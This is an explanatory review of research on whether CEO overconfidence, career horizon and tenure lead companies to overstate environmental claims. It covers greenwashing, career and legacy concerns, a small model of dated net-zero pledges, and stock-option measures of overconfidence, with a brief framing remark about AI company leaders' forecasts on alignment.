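# CEO overconfidence, career horizon and tenure in environmental claims and in AI leaders' claims about alignment

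## Executives and the environmental claims their companies make

Large companies make public claims about their effect on the environment in annual reports, in advertising, on social media and in pledges to reach a target by a given year. In 2011 about 20% of the companies in the S&P 500 index published a yearly sustainability report. *Is ESG a Managerial Style?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a later figure of 92%. Some of these claims are exaggerated, and researchers in management, accounting and finance have asked whether companies exaggerate more when their chief executive officer (CEO) is overconfident, close to retirement, new to the job or long in it. A similar question applies to the heads of AI companies when they talk about alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. They too forecast progress on a hard problem to an audience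 that cannot easily check their claims.

Most of the environmental evidence is correlational, and much of it measures how well companies behave, not how honestly they describe their behaviour.

### Greenwashing, decoupling and kinds of claim

Greenwashing is communication that makes a company's environmental record or prospects look better than they are. Hofmann and Zacherl, in *Greenwashing and CEO integrity*, use a narrower definition from Lyon and Montgomery, which covers only disclosure that aims to mislead people into an overly favourable view of a firm's environmental performance. This excludes the case of a CEO who sincerely believes in a target that the company has no realistic way of hitting, because that CEO misleads people without intending to. The broader definition suits research on overconfidence better because it includes such cases, and researchers can apply it without inferring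 motives from a company's filings.

Decoupling is a gap between what a company says and what it does, whether or not anyone intends it. It overlaps with greenwashing but is not the same, because a company that does more than it says has also decoupled.

A company can greenwash through accurate statements that together give a misleading picture. The German energy company RWE regularly tweeted about its commitment to renewable energy, and every such tweet could be accurate, but the environmental law charity ClientEarth still included the company in its "Greenwashing Files". To detect this kind of greenwashing, Hofmann and Zacherl counted tweets containing environmental words from large German companies between 2015 and 2020, and compared the counts with changes in the companies' carbon emissions. Increases in emissions were associated with more of these tweets when the wording of the CEO's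 letters to shareholders suggested deceptiveness, and with fewer when the letters seemed truthful. Too few studies in this field compare claims with performance as this one does, but its measure is rough, because a word count doesn't distinguish boasts from apologies and communications departments may well have drafted the letters.

Claims also differ in when anyone can check them. "Our emissions fell by 12% last year" is about past performance, and a reader can immediately compare it with measured emissions. "We run our warehouses on renewable power" is about present practice, and checking it requires seeing the company's contracts and meters. "We will reach net zero by 2040" is a dated pledge, a public promise to reach a stated result by a stated year. Nobody can show that the company has missed it until 2040, when the CEO who made it may have been gone for a decade. The pledge can still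 overstate the company's prospects if no plan or budget would plausibly achieve it, but showing this today requires making a forecast.

### The theory that a company reflects its leaders

Upper echelons theory gives a reason to study CEOs. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that top managers' backgrounds "partially" predict a company's strategic choices and results. According to Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory*, managers' values and ways of thinking influence how they interpret a situation, and therefore what they decide. For example, two CEOs can look at the same forecast of carbon prices, and one may see a cost to lobby against while the other sees a market for a new product.

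Other schools of thought give executives much less influence. Institutional theorists hold that companies come under pressure to resemble one another, and population ecologists stress inertia, so on either view a new CEO mostly continues what the company was already doing. A common compromise is that CEOs matter in proportion to their discretion, meaning the range of options open to them. They seem to have a fair amount of discretion over environmental policy, because much of it goes beyond what the law requires. In a 2007 survey for the United Nations Global Compact, 71% of firms said the CEO was in charge of social responsibility strategy. Hofmann and Zacherl extend the argument to disclosure, because they see the CEO as the most influential person, though not the only one, in deciding what a company publishes.

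The theory implies that executives' traits matter, but not which traits or in which direction. Predicting greenwashing requires assuming a further motive, such as a wish to impress future employers or to be well remembered.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is believing that one's abilities, prospects or forecasts are better or more certain than the facts support. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy pointed out that psychologists had been using the word for three different errors.

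Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance or chances. Professional golfers typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, but the average is closer to 55% (Collins, *Overconfident about overconfidence*). Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people, as when 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. Overprecision is being too certain that one is right. Psychologists ask people, for example, to give a range they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

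It would be natural to assume that someone prone to one of these errors is prone to the others, and researchers often have. But overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate how well they did and also believe, wrongly, that they did worse than others. On easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without any vanity at all. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand, and they fall back on it more heavily when judging others:

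estimate = w × (prior expectation) + (1 − w) × (impression of how it went)

Here w lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger for other people than for oneself. Suppose a student expected to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz that turns out to be hard, and his gut feeling afterwards is 3, which is correct. With w at 0.25 for himself, he guesses that he scored 3.5. With w at 0.75 for his classmates, he guesses that they scored 4.5. If they also scored 3, he has overestimated his own score and also ranked himself too low.

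Running a steel company without emissions is clearly a hard task. The quiz results concern tasks people have just finished, so they may not apply here. If they do, a CEO could badly overestimate the company's chances while believing that its rivals are further ahead. Evidence of one form of overconfidence is therefore weak evidence of another. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, criticizes business stories for the same reason, arguing that people's belief that they drive better than average does not show that overconfidence led someone into a disastrous merger.

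Researchers also disagree about whether overconfidence is a stable trait. Upper echelons research largely has to assume that it is when it uses a sign of overconfidence in one part of a CEO's life, often the handling of personal stock options, to predict behaviour in another. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) report strong evidence that the trait is stable across domains, forms and time. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, call their own evidence mixed. They had baseball fans predict games, solve visual puzzles and guess people's weights. Overprecision on one task correlated with overprecision on another at 0.68 on average, but for overestimation the figure was only 0.12. The participants were not executives, but if the correlation were as low among CEOs, a CEO's overestimation of the share price would be a poor guide to overestimation of the company's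 emission cuts.

### Career horizon and tenure

Tenure is the number of years an executive has already served in the post, while career horizon is the number of years left before retirement or expected departure. A long tenure does not necessarily mean a short career horizon.

Ruth is 45 and has run her company for ten years. Frank is 63 and took over his last month. If both retire at 65, Ruth has a long tenure and a career horizon of twenty years, while Frank has almost no tenure and a horizon of two. Suppose both pledge in 2026 to reach net zero by 2040. Ruth will be 59 then and could still be in the job to answer for the pledge, while Frank will be 77 and retired. A study that sorted CEOs by tenure alone would group Frank with 40-year-old newcomers who may have to live with their promises for decades.

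The effects of tenure and career horizon are hard to separate in real data because each year in the job adds a year to a CEO's tenure and takes one off the horizon. Only comparisons between CEOs who started at different ages can separate them. *Driving ESG performance* (2024) makes a similar comparison for European listed companies from 2010 to 2021. It examines how a change of CEO affects a company's score for environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, and whether the new CEO's career horizon alters that effect. The score does not measure whether the company's claims are true.

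Measuring a CEO's career horizon also takes some guesswork about when they will leave, whereas tenure is on record. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) counts a departure as a natural retirement if the CEO is aged 63 to 71 and the company is reasonably profitable. By that standard, Frank's retirement could be natural whether he left now or in eight years.

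### How much a CEO can matter

The best-known estimate of how much any of these traits could matter also comes from Wernicke and colleagues, who attribute about 30% of the variance in American companies' corporate social responsibility (CSR) scores to the CEO. In KLD, the larger of their two databases, analysts mark each item on a list of strengths and concerns as present or absent, and a company's score is its number of strengths minus its number of concerns. The score rates a company's conduct, not whether its claims are honest.

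CSR scores differ across companies and years, and knowing who was CEO accounts for about 30% of that variance after controlling for other factors. This does not mean that the CEO determines 30% of a company's score. Wernicke and colleagues estimated the share in four steps, using 6,909 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed in one year). The calendar year alone accounted for 3.9% of the variance. Adding the average score of other companies in the industry explained another 4.1%, and adding the company's condition just before the CEO arrived, including its previous CSR score, explained another 33.8%. Adding an indicator for each of the 1,199 CEOs raised the explained share by 29.8 percentage points, leaving 28.4% unexplained. The CEO share was 30.3% in a second database, Asset4, and 27.7% for the environmental part of the KLD score alone.

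The answer depends heavily on the yardstick. Imagine a firm whose three successive CEOs score 5, 10 and 12. The firm's average is 9, so a traditional method credits the second CEO with 1 point. The "CEO in context" technique, which Hambrick and Quigley (2014) devised and Wernicke and colleagues adopted, compares her with her predecessor and credits her with 5. Neither is obviously wrong. Comparing her with an average that includes her own successor is odd, but so is giving her full credit for a rise that may have been under way already. Wernicke and colleagues ran the alternatives on KLD as well and left readers to choose:

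| Method | What it relies on | CEO share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| CEO in context | Change from what the CEO inherited | 29.8% |
| Multilevel model | Firm, industry and CEO differences estimated together | 22.3% |
| Movers and their firms' other CEOs | Differences within firms, plus movers' records across firms | 15.3% |
| Sequential analysis of variance | What is left after the firm's own average | 12.7% |
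| Movers only | The same person's record at two or more firms | 6.8% |

The lowest figure is based on only 48 CEOs, who may be unusual. The range is even wider when other studies are included. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2019), in *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*, attribute 59% of the variation in CSR scores to the CEO.

Chance can inflate all of these numbers. Suppose a die roll set every company's score each year. One CEO who served three years might average 4.7 and the next 2.7, and the difference would show up as a CEO effect in a model with a label for each CEO. In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza ran a similar test, with random numbers in place of company profits, and got a "CEO effect" of 13.3%. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) repeated the test and got 11.0%, about what chance alone should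 produce. The sample had 3,627 CEOs at 1,399 firms, so the CEO labels added 2,228 averages to a model fitted to 20,348 firm-years, and 2,228 divided by 20,348 is about 11%.

The standard remedy is adjusted R², which lowers the explained share of variation to account for the number of labels in the model. It reduced Quigley and Graffin's CEO effect to zero on the random numbers and from 18.0% to 13.0% on real profits. Wernicke and colleagues also used it. Without this adjustment, their 1,199 labels on 6,909 firm-years would appear to explain around 17% of the variation in pure noise. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) found in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* that the adjustment markedly lowers the CEO share of profits under Hambrick and Quigley's technique, though the share was still about a third.

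Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, was not persuaded. He argued that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of CEOs on performance is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the method. The adjustment only deals with luck that changes from year to year, so a five-year run of luck is still attributed to whoever holds the job. Wernicke and colleagues anticipate the objection about luck, arguing that chance does not affect CSR because CSR follows from deliberate decisions. That seems too strong for a rating, since a chemical spill or a change in the rater's checklist can move a score. Their estimate barely shifted, however, when they allowed for the changes in KLD's coverage and methods.

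Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, randomly assigned managers to firms where they had never worked, and found that the apparent influence of individual managers was generally as strong as in the real data. They studied financial measures such as debt and research spending, not CSR, but the result is worrying because the estimates from CEOs who moved use the same method.

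A CEO's apparent influence on CSR scores may partly be influence over what the company says about itself. Cai and colleagues warn that companies may design their policies, which they often describe in unaudited reports, to maximise a rating. The same team's slides, *ESG management style*, allow a rough comparison between scores and emissions. Adding managers to a model that already accounted for the firm raised the explained variance in CSR scores by 5.57 percentage points, compared with 0.61 points for toxic emissions at individual facilities. Differences between facilities left less variance in emissions to explain, but managers also accounted for a smaller fraction of what was left, about 5% compared with 13% for the scores. For green patents the fraction was about 14%, so managers don't consistently explain more of the scores than of other outcomes.

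Even a reliable estimate of the CEO share would not show whether CEOs cause their companies' environmental promises. A board that wants bold promises can hire someone who likes making them, and the CEO's personality would then predict the promises without causing them. Wernicke and colleagues separately analyzed 359 CEO changes that followed a death, an illness or a natural retirement, where the board had not forced the timing, and the share was still 26.9%. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because the board picks the successor in those cases too.

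Overconfidence can account for only part of the variance in scores explained by everything lasting about a CEO, whether that share is 30% or 7%. This limit does not apply to career horizon and tenure, which change every year that a CEO stays. The CEO share captures only what is constant over the whole term, so if executives behave differently as retirement approaches, much of that change would be in the 28.4% of variance that Wernicke and colleagues could not explain.

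## Why an overconfident or departing executive might overstate

An executive who promises something the company will probably not achieve may sincerely believe the promise, or may know better and make it anyway because someone else will face the consequences when it fails. Overconfidence mostly leads executives to believe their own promises, while a short career horizon mostly lets them escape the consequences. An executive can be both overconfident and close to leaving, but the two lead to different sorts of promise.

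### Delusion and deception

Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) drew much the same distinction in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* to explain why tunnels and railways cost more than planners forecast. They call it delusion when planners focus on the details of their own project, imagine it going well and neglect how similar projects turned out. Psychology students made this mistake about their theses, though they had little to gain from it. The theses took 55 days on average, 22 more than the students had predicted.

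Promoters practice deception when they deliberately skew forecasts to win funding over rival projects. A study of 234 rail and road projects listed deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause of inaccuracy for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to government funding, since rail projects typically compete for grants while road funding tends to be allocated in blocks.

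They expect delusion where people get poor feedback and deception where people gain from being wrong. Weather forecasters learn every day how they did and have no reason to lie, so their forecasts are roughly unbiased. Small business owners stand to lose mostly their own money, yet a third of them feel certain of success even though over 80% of such ventures fail. Computer game companies get plenty of feedback but still announce release dates that they miss, because an early date can discourage customers from buying a competitor's game. The largest errors occur when feedback is poor and people also gain from being wrong. A net-zero pledge seems to meet both conditions, since a CEO may make only one in a career, wins approval immediately and waits decades for the result.

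*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that bias in big projects that have top management's attention comes mainly from deliberate misrepresentation, though honest optimism probably contributes. The proposition draws heavily on projects whose promoters needed somebody's approval. A CEO can announce a climate target without winning a grant, so the proposition gives less reason to suspect deception in climate pledges.

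Some overstatements are harder to classify as sincere or insincere. Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, describe a manager who advertises the company's green practices today and intends to pay for them later, but prefers to wait again when the time comes. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, which means being impatient about immediate costs and benefits and patient about distant ones. The manager sincerely intended to follow through but was wrong to expect it. Delmas and Burbano also point out that managers can underestimate the chance that a regulator or journalist will expose their greenwashing, so an overconfident CEO isn't necessarily sincere.

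### Career concerns

Career concerns are an executive's wish to impress those who decide on future jobs and pay. Bengt Holmström gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, where a manager's results each year have three parts:

output = talent + effort + luck

Employers see only a manager's output. Each year they subtract the effort they assume the manager made, treat the rest as a noisy measure of talent, and use it to set the next wage. Extra effort makes the manager look more talented, so it can raise later wages even without a bonus.

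Overstating helps a manager most early on, when employers know least about the manager's talent. If they are as uncertain about a new manager's talent as they are about one year's luck, the first year's output gets a weight of 1/2 in their estimate of that talent. By the tenth year, the latest output gets a weight of only 1/11.

In Holmström's model, employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, but a manager who stopped making it would look less talented than he was, so he has to continue. If investors also allow for exaggeration in green claims, a CEO who reports modestly and accurately will look like a laggard. Companies do face something like this pressure. According to Delmas and Burbano, the bank UBS adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that its public commitments lagged behind those of competitors.

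In Holmström's model, employers learn about a worker's ability by watching their performance, so the strength of career concerns depends partly on tenure. In *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, Gibbons and Murphy (1992) argued that it also depends on career horizon, because a good reputation is worth more to someone who will draw a salary for another twenty years than to someone with two years left. They concluded that explicit performance pay should be strongest near retirement, to replace the weakening career concerns, and found support for this in how CEOs' pay moved with share prices.

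The two arguments can conflict, as they do for Ruth, the 45-year-old with ten years in the job, and Frank, the 63-year-old newcomer. Ruth has far more career left to protect, but employers have largely made up their minds about her. They know little about Frank as a CEO, but he has only two years to benefit from a better reputation. We can't tell from theory alone which of them cares more about impressing people.

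An environmental record can contribute to such a reputation. *Corporate social performance and the managerial labor market* tracked departing CEOs and found that those from companies with better social performance were more likely to get another executive job and to move to a larger public company. The study measured the companies' performance, not the accuracy of their claims. But if future employers can't tell real improvement from good presentation, the CEO has reason to choose whichever is cheaper.

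Career concerns can also discourage exaggeration, if the truth comes out while the executive still needs a job. But *Learning through a Smokescreen* cites an argument by Fudenberg and Tirole that when recent results count for more than old ones, managers gain by distorting reported earnings to stay in the job longer.

### The horizon problem

A departing executive has little personal reason to spend money now on benefits that will arrive after they leave. Economists call this the horizon problem. *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) studied industries that do a lot of research and development (R&D), where cutting the budget raises this year's earnings at the expense of later products. CEOs spent less on R&D in their final years, though owning stock in the company reduced the effect. The paper found no sign that the cuts were linked to poor performance, which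 counts against the explanation that struggling companies both cut research and lose their CEOs.

Not every study finds that departing CEOs cut investment. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992), Gibbons and Murphy expected such cuts but found that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be largest in a CEO's last years. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* accepts that the cuts happen but doubts the usual explanation, because R&D spending is public and boards can adjust a CEO's pay to deter opportunistic cuts. The magazine strategy+business describes a study of CEOs on fixed-term contracts that did find cuts, with investment falling by 8% in the second-to-last year and by another 9% in the last.

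The relevant horizon may be when an executive's stock vests rather than when they retire. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013) found in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* that investment grew more slowly when CEOs' shares and options were about to vest. So Ruth could behave like someone about to leave if much of her stock vests next year.

These studies all measure spending, not claims. But a pledge brings approval now and expenses later, the reverse of research, so an executive who would cut research before leaving has the same reason to make generous promises.

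### Legacy concerns

Legacy concerns, meaning an executive's wish to be well remembered after leaving, work against the horizon problem because the executive still cares about what happens to the company after departure. Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu distinguish two kinds of legacy concern in *CEO career horizon and innovation*. Some CEOs want to conserve their existing legacy, which is how Matta and Beamish (2008), in *The accentuated CEO career horizon problem*, explain caution about foreign acquisitions near retirement. Others want to build a new one by doing something of lasting value. Joo and colleagues give the example of Ben van Beurden, who invested heavily in risky renewable-energy patents at Shell as he neared retirement age.

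A CEO protecting an existing legacy should avoid pledges that might later look foolish, but one still building a legacy may prefer a grand pledge and may or may not fund it. Concern for legacy can even encourage overstatement, because people sometimes get credit for starting a project, however much it ends up costing. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, publicized a low budget for the Sydney Opera House and told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop it. The building opened ten years late and cost 102 million Australian dollars instead of seven million.

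Career concerns do not always end at retirement either. Kang (2016), in *Labor Market Evaluation Versus Legacy Conservation*, found that companies with retiring CEOs committed less to social responsibility, but that the drop was smaller when the CEO retired at an older age or stayed on the company's board. Kang suggests that these CEOs feel less pressure to impress the people who offer directorships, so they can focus more on their legacy. This study also provides evidence about conduct rather than claims.

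In *From dawn to dusk*, Cabreros, de la Fuente and Velasco (2024) added together CEOs' career and legacy concerns to predict how a company's ESG score changes with the CEO's age. Both concerns give the CEO a reason to seek a good reputation through ESG. Career concerns fall with age and reach zero at retirement, while legacy concerns rise. They predicted that ESG effort would follow an inverted U, peaking in mid-career, and European ESG scores followed that shape.

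The prediction depends on how the two curves bend. Cabreros and colleagues assume that career concerns fall slowly at first and faster near retirement, and that legacy concerns rise quickly and then level off. The invented numbers below show the sum of the two concerns under this assumption and two others, with career concerns listed first in each pair.

| Assumption | Young CEO | Midway | Retirement |
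|---|---|---|---|
| Career concerns fall late, legacy concerns rise early | 10 + 0 = 10 | 7.5 + 7.5 = 15 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Both change at a steady rate | 10 + 0 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Career concerns fall early, legacy concerns rise late | 10 + 0 = 10 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

So the same two motives can produce a hump, a flat line or a dip. It seems plausible that people start to think about their legacy only when retirement is close, which would favour the dip. Joo and colleagues predict a U shape, though for a different outcome, radical green innovation in oil and gas companies. An ESG score rates conduct, partly from what companies disclose. An executive who wants a good reputation could seek it through real improvements or through boasts, and the combined strength of the two motives does not determine how much of each they choose.

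### A small model of a dated pledge

The following model is only an illustration, and apart from the rate at which CEOs leave, its numbers are invented. A dated pledge brings the executive a benefit B now, in praise or investor goodwill. If the company misses the target, the executive pays a penalty P, but only if still in office at the deadline. The expected cost of the pledge is

q × P × (1 − h)^T

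where q is the chance of failure as the executive sees it, h is the chance of leaving in any given year, and T is the number of years to the deadline. The last factor, (1 − h)^T, is the chance of still being in the job when the deadline arrives. The executive makes the pledge if the expected cost is below B.

Let B be 1 and P be 5, so that being caught is five times as bad as being praised is good. CEOs who left major listed companies in 2025 had served 7.1 years on average, according to Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index*, which gives a rough estimate for h of 1/7.1, or about 0.14. An executive with that chance of leaving each year has a 64% chance of still being in office after 3 years and a 2% chance after 25.

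Suppose three executives could make the same pledge, which has a 60% chance of failing. The first estimates that chance correctly. The second is overconfident and puts it at 20%. The third estimates it correctly but, like Frank, will certainly retire in two years. The table gives the expected cost to each executive, and the pledge is worth making for those whose cost is below 1.

| Executive | 1-year pledge | 3-year pledge | 25-year pledge |
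|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic (q = 0.6, h = 0.14) | 2.58 | 1.91 | 0.07 |
| Overconfident (q = 0.2, h = 0.14) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Realistic, retiring in two years | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the realistic executive makes only the distant pledge, which could have any deadline eight or more years away. The retiring executive won't promise anything for next year but will promise something for the year after he leaves. The overconfident executive makes all three pledges.

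The exact departure rate matters little here. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O’Kelley and Combe, 2026) reports that CEOs who left in the first half of 2026 had served 9.0 years on average, which would put h at about 0.11. The realistic executive's costs would then be 2.1 for the 3-year pledge and 0.16 for the 25-year one, and the choices would be the same. A constant h is still too simple, because at 0.14 a year, 53% of departing CEOs would leave within five years, whereas Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) found that nearly 40% of American CEOs who left in 2025 had done so.

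Legacy concerns would change the result more. Suppose the executive still loses 2, through embarrassment or a tarnished name, if the pledge fails after they leave. The realistic executive's expected loss from the 25-year pledge then rises from 0.07 to about 1.24, and the pledge is no longer worth making. It is unclear whether anyone feels a failure 25 years away that keenly.

Raising the penalty an executive faces while in office deters distant pledges much less than near ones. A penalty of about 2.6 times the benefit deters the realistic executive from making the 3-year pledge. Deterring the overconfident one takes about 7.9 times the benefit, three times as much, because that executive thinks the penalty will probably never apply. For the 25-year pledge, even the realistic executive would have to face a penalty of about 72 times the benefit.

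### Near promises and distant ones

If a short horizon drives overstatement, pledges should cluster at dates after the executive expects to leave. Overconfidence should also produce promises that fall due soon, when people can see whether they were kept and the executive is still there to answer for them. A distant pledge is weak evidence of overconfidence, because in the model every executive makes one.

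Missing a promise with a near deadline is better evidence of overconfidence, but it isn't proof, because the realistic executive would also make the 3-year pledge if B were 2 instead of 1. The game companies may be in this position with their release dates, if the sales they take from competitors outweigh the embarrassment of a delay.

Earnings forecasts can soon be checked against the profits a company reports. Hribar and Yang (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting*, identified overconfident CEOs at large American companies from the stock options they held and how the press described them. These CEOs gave more optimistic forecasts with narrower ranges, and missed them more often. They were also more likely to issue a forecast, though only on some of the measures. The study compares claims with outcomes, but the claims are about profits, and environmental targets are usually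 vaguer and easier to redefine.

Hribar and Yang distinguish over-optimism from miscalibration, which correspond closely to overestimation and overprecision. The two affect q differently, because overestimation makes every target look easier, while overprecision does so only for targets below the CEO's own forecast. Suppose a company can expect to cut its emissions by 35%, give or take 10 points (one standard deviation of a bell curve). A 30% pledge then has a 31% chance of failing. An overprecise CEO who thinks the margin is only 5 points would put that chance at 16% and be more willing to make the pledge. But the same CEO would put the chance of missing a 40% target at 84%, when it is really 69%, and would be warier of that target than a well-calibrated colleague.

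### Overconfidence can also raise real investment

Overconfidence can affect what executives fund as well as what they say, because someone who thinks a project will succeed has more reason to fund it. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2010) models this using career concerns. In the model, a CEO can stick with the established strategy, which gives the market no information about their ability, or try something new. Success persuades the market that the CEO is talented, while failure suggests the opposite and may lead to dismissal.

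Suppose talented CEOs succeed 60% of the time and untalented ones 30%, and the market puts the chance that a CEO is talented at 50%. By the market's estimate, the chance of success is then 45%. An overconfident CEO who is 80% sure of being talented puts it at 54%, and so will innovate at a cost that would deter a CEO who accepts the 45% estimate. The wish to impress employers leads to a real project in this example, although it could also motivate an exaggerated claim.

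Galasso and Simcoe tested the idea on 290 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. An overconfident CEO's arrival was associated with a 25% to 35% increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and a similar increase in R&D spending. This suggests more than talk, though the patents covered all kinds of technology, not just environmental technology. The board may matter too. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023), in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?*, found that the link between overconfidence and breakthrough innovations was strongest where the board had both expertise and power. Overconfident CEOs achieved fewer breakthroughs under powerful boards without expertise than under boards with little of either.

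Environmental conduct shows some sign of the same thing. In a working paper on 1,600 American companies from 2010 to 2020, Das and Saha found that companies with optimistic CEOs tended to emit less greenhouse gas. They measured emissions but not the companies' claims about them.

This makes the effect of overconfidence on the gap between words and deeds uncertain. A realistic CEO might promise to cut emissions by 20% and do so. An overconfident successor might promise 40%, spend more on the effort and achieve 30%. The company would then be cleaner, but its claims would be less accurate. If the successor had promised 30%, there would have been no gap. The theory doesn't determine whether promises or results grow faster with overconfidence. The horizon problem gives a firmer prediction, because a departing CEO has reason both to promise more and to spend less on keeping the promise, at least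 if legacy concerns are weak.

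## How researchers measure overconfidence, career horizon and overstated claims

Researchers can't directly observe how confident a CEO is or when the CEO expects to leave, so they use proxies, such as what CEOs do with their stock options or how far they are from 65. Some of these proxies may mostly measure something else.

### Holding options too long

A stock option gives a CEO the right to buy company shares at a fixed exercise price. The CEO can use the option only after it vests, and it typically expires ten years after the board grants it. Malmendier and Tate (2004) built the option-holding measure in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*. Under this measure, CEOs count as overconfident if they keep options that a cautious person would have cashed in.

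CEOs are less able than most outside investors to spread their risk. Their salary and reputation already depend on the company, and they can't sell their stock options or bet against the company's shares to offset the risk. Once the share price is well above the exercise price, a cautious CEO should therefore exercise the options, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere.

Suppose the exercise price is $20 and the shares trade at $35, so that cashing in brings $15. The CEO has another $7.50 in savings for each option. In a year the shares will be at either $49 or $25, which would make the option worth $29 or $5. If the two are equally likely, waiting brings $17 on average, $2 more than cashing in. But a cautious person minds losing $10 more than they enjoy gaining $14. One standard way to express this is

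satisfaction = −1 / (2 × wealth²)

which economists call a relative risk aversion of 3. By this formula, waiting is only as good as a certain $9.22, so the CEO should take the $15. Waiting becomes the better choice only for someone who puts the chance of a rise above 78%.

Malmendier and Tate used a more realistic model by Hall and Murphy with the same risk aversion, and assumed that the CEO has about two-thirds of their wealth in company stock. This gave a threshold of 67% "in the money", meaning a share price 67% above the exercise price. For an option with a $20 exercise price, the threshold is $20 × 1.67 = $33.40. A CEO with only half their wealth in the company can wait longer, so the threshold rises to 100%, or $40. Because nobody knew the CEOs' actual wealth or attitude to risk, Malmendier and Tate applied one threshold to everyone, then repeated the analysis with other thresholds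 from 50% to 150%.

Suppose Ruth, the 45-year-old with ten years in the job, received options at $20 in 2018. The Holder67 test applies to the fifth year after the grant. The shares reach $36 in 2023, and by the end of that year Ruth hasn't exercised any of the options. One delay isn't enough to classify her as overconfident, but if she does the same with another package in 2025, she counts as overconfident from 2023 onwards. If the shares had peaked at $33 in 2023, that year's delay would not have counted.

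Malmendier and Tate applied Holder67 only to the 113 CEOs who had at least two chances to fail it, and 58 of them did. Their stricter test, Longholder, identifies CEOs who kept an option until the last year of its life, as 85 of 661 did. The median option they kept was 253% in the money, which for a $20 exercise price means a share price of about $70. A cautious person would probably have exercised it by then. The two tests had a correlation of only 0.25, so a study's results could depend on which one it uses.

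Both tests target overestimation. They may miss overprecision, because a CEO who is too certain about the future share price expects it to vary less, which makes holding an option less attractive.

### Other reasons to hold options

A CEO might keep options because of inside knowledge that the shares are about to rise. Malmendier and Tate argue that such knowledge would come and go, whereas CEOs in their sample who had held options past the threshold before were more likely to do it again. Holding options past the threshold also beat cashing them in and buying the S&P 500 only 46% of the time. This is good evidence that most of these CEOs had no inside knowledge, though some may have.

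Other CEOs may hold options to put off paying tax, to signal to investors that the company has good prospects, or because they don't mind risk. Malmendier and Tate answer these alternative explanations mainly with their finding that companies whose CEOs held options too long invested more when they had plenty of cash. An overconfident CEO has reason to do this, because a CEO who thinks the market undervalues the company's shares won't want to issue new ones to pay for projects. A CEO who is only postponing tax has no such reason, and successful signalling should make a company less dependent on its own cash.

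That answer doesn't apply to environmental claims. A CEO who tolerates risk may be more willing to risk being caught greenwashing, and one who holds options to impress investors may make green claims for the same reason. Either could produce a correlation between option holding and overstated claims even if the CEOs aren't overconfident.

If overconfidence is a lasting trait, CEOs should also keep the label when they change companies. Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek, in *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, checked this for 35 CEOs who had led two companies. Holder67 classified 57% of them as overconfident at one company but not at the other. Assigning each label by coin toss would have given about 50%. The mismatch was 41% in a group of 635 executives. Executives tended to hold their options at companies with good growth prospects, plenty of cash and little debt,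 and to exercise them at weaker ones.

Some of these mismatches may be errors. The database often lacked details of individual grants, so Bayat and colleagues estimated an average exercise price for each executive. An executive with equal numbers of options at $10 and $50 has an average exercise price of $30. At a share price of $45, the options appear to be 50% in the money based on that average, which is below the threshold, even though half of them are 350% in the money. Several well-known studies of overconfidence used the same method, so their labels may be equally unreliable.

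The influence of company performance is a particular problem for environmental research. A company whose shares have risen sharply can afford cleaner factories and a bigger communications department. Its CEO is also more likely to be labelled overconfident, because the label depends on owning options that are far enough in the money.

### A check against psychological assessments

Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option-holding measure with assessments of CEOs' personalities. The consulting firm ghSMART had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs, each for about four hours, and graded them on 30 characteristics. Sixty-seven of the candidates became CEOs of public companies, and nine of those CEOs were Longholders.

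The Longholders had lower grades for listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and organization, among other things. Psychologists have found similar weaknesses in overconfident people, which supports the measure. However, the Longholders also scored lower on general ability, a summary of all the grades, so they might have kept their options because they couldn't work out when to exercise them. To separate the two explanations, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the investment test with a control for ability, and the link between Longholder and cash-driven investment remained. They conclude that Longholder captures a distinct aspect of overconfidence.

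This is encouraging, but nine CEOs is a very small sample, and ghSMART never rated overconfidence itself. Another low grade was for sticking to commitments, so researchers who find that Longholders miss their climate targets could attribute this to overconfidence when these CEOs may just not follow through.

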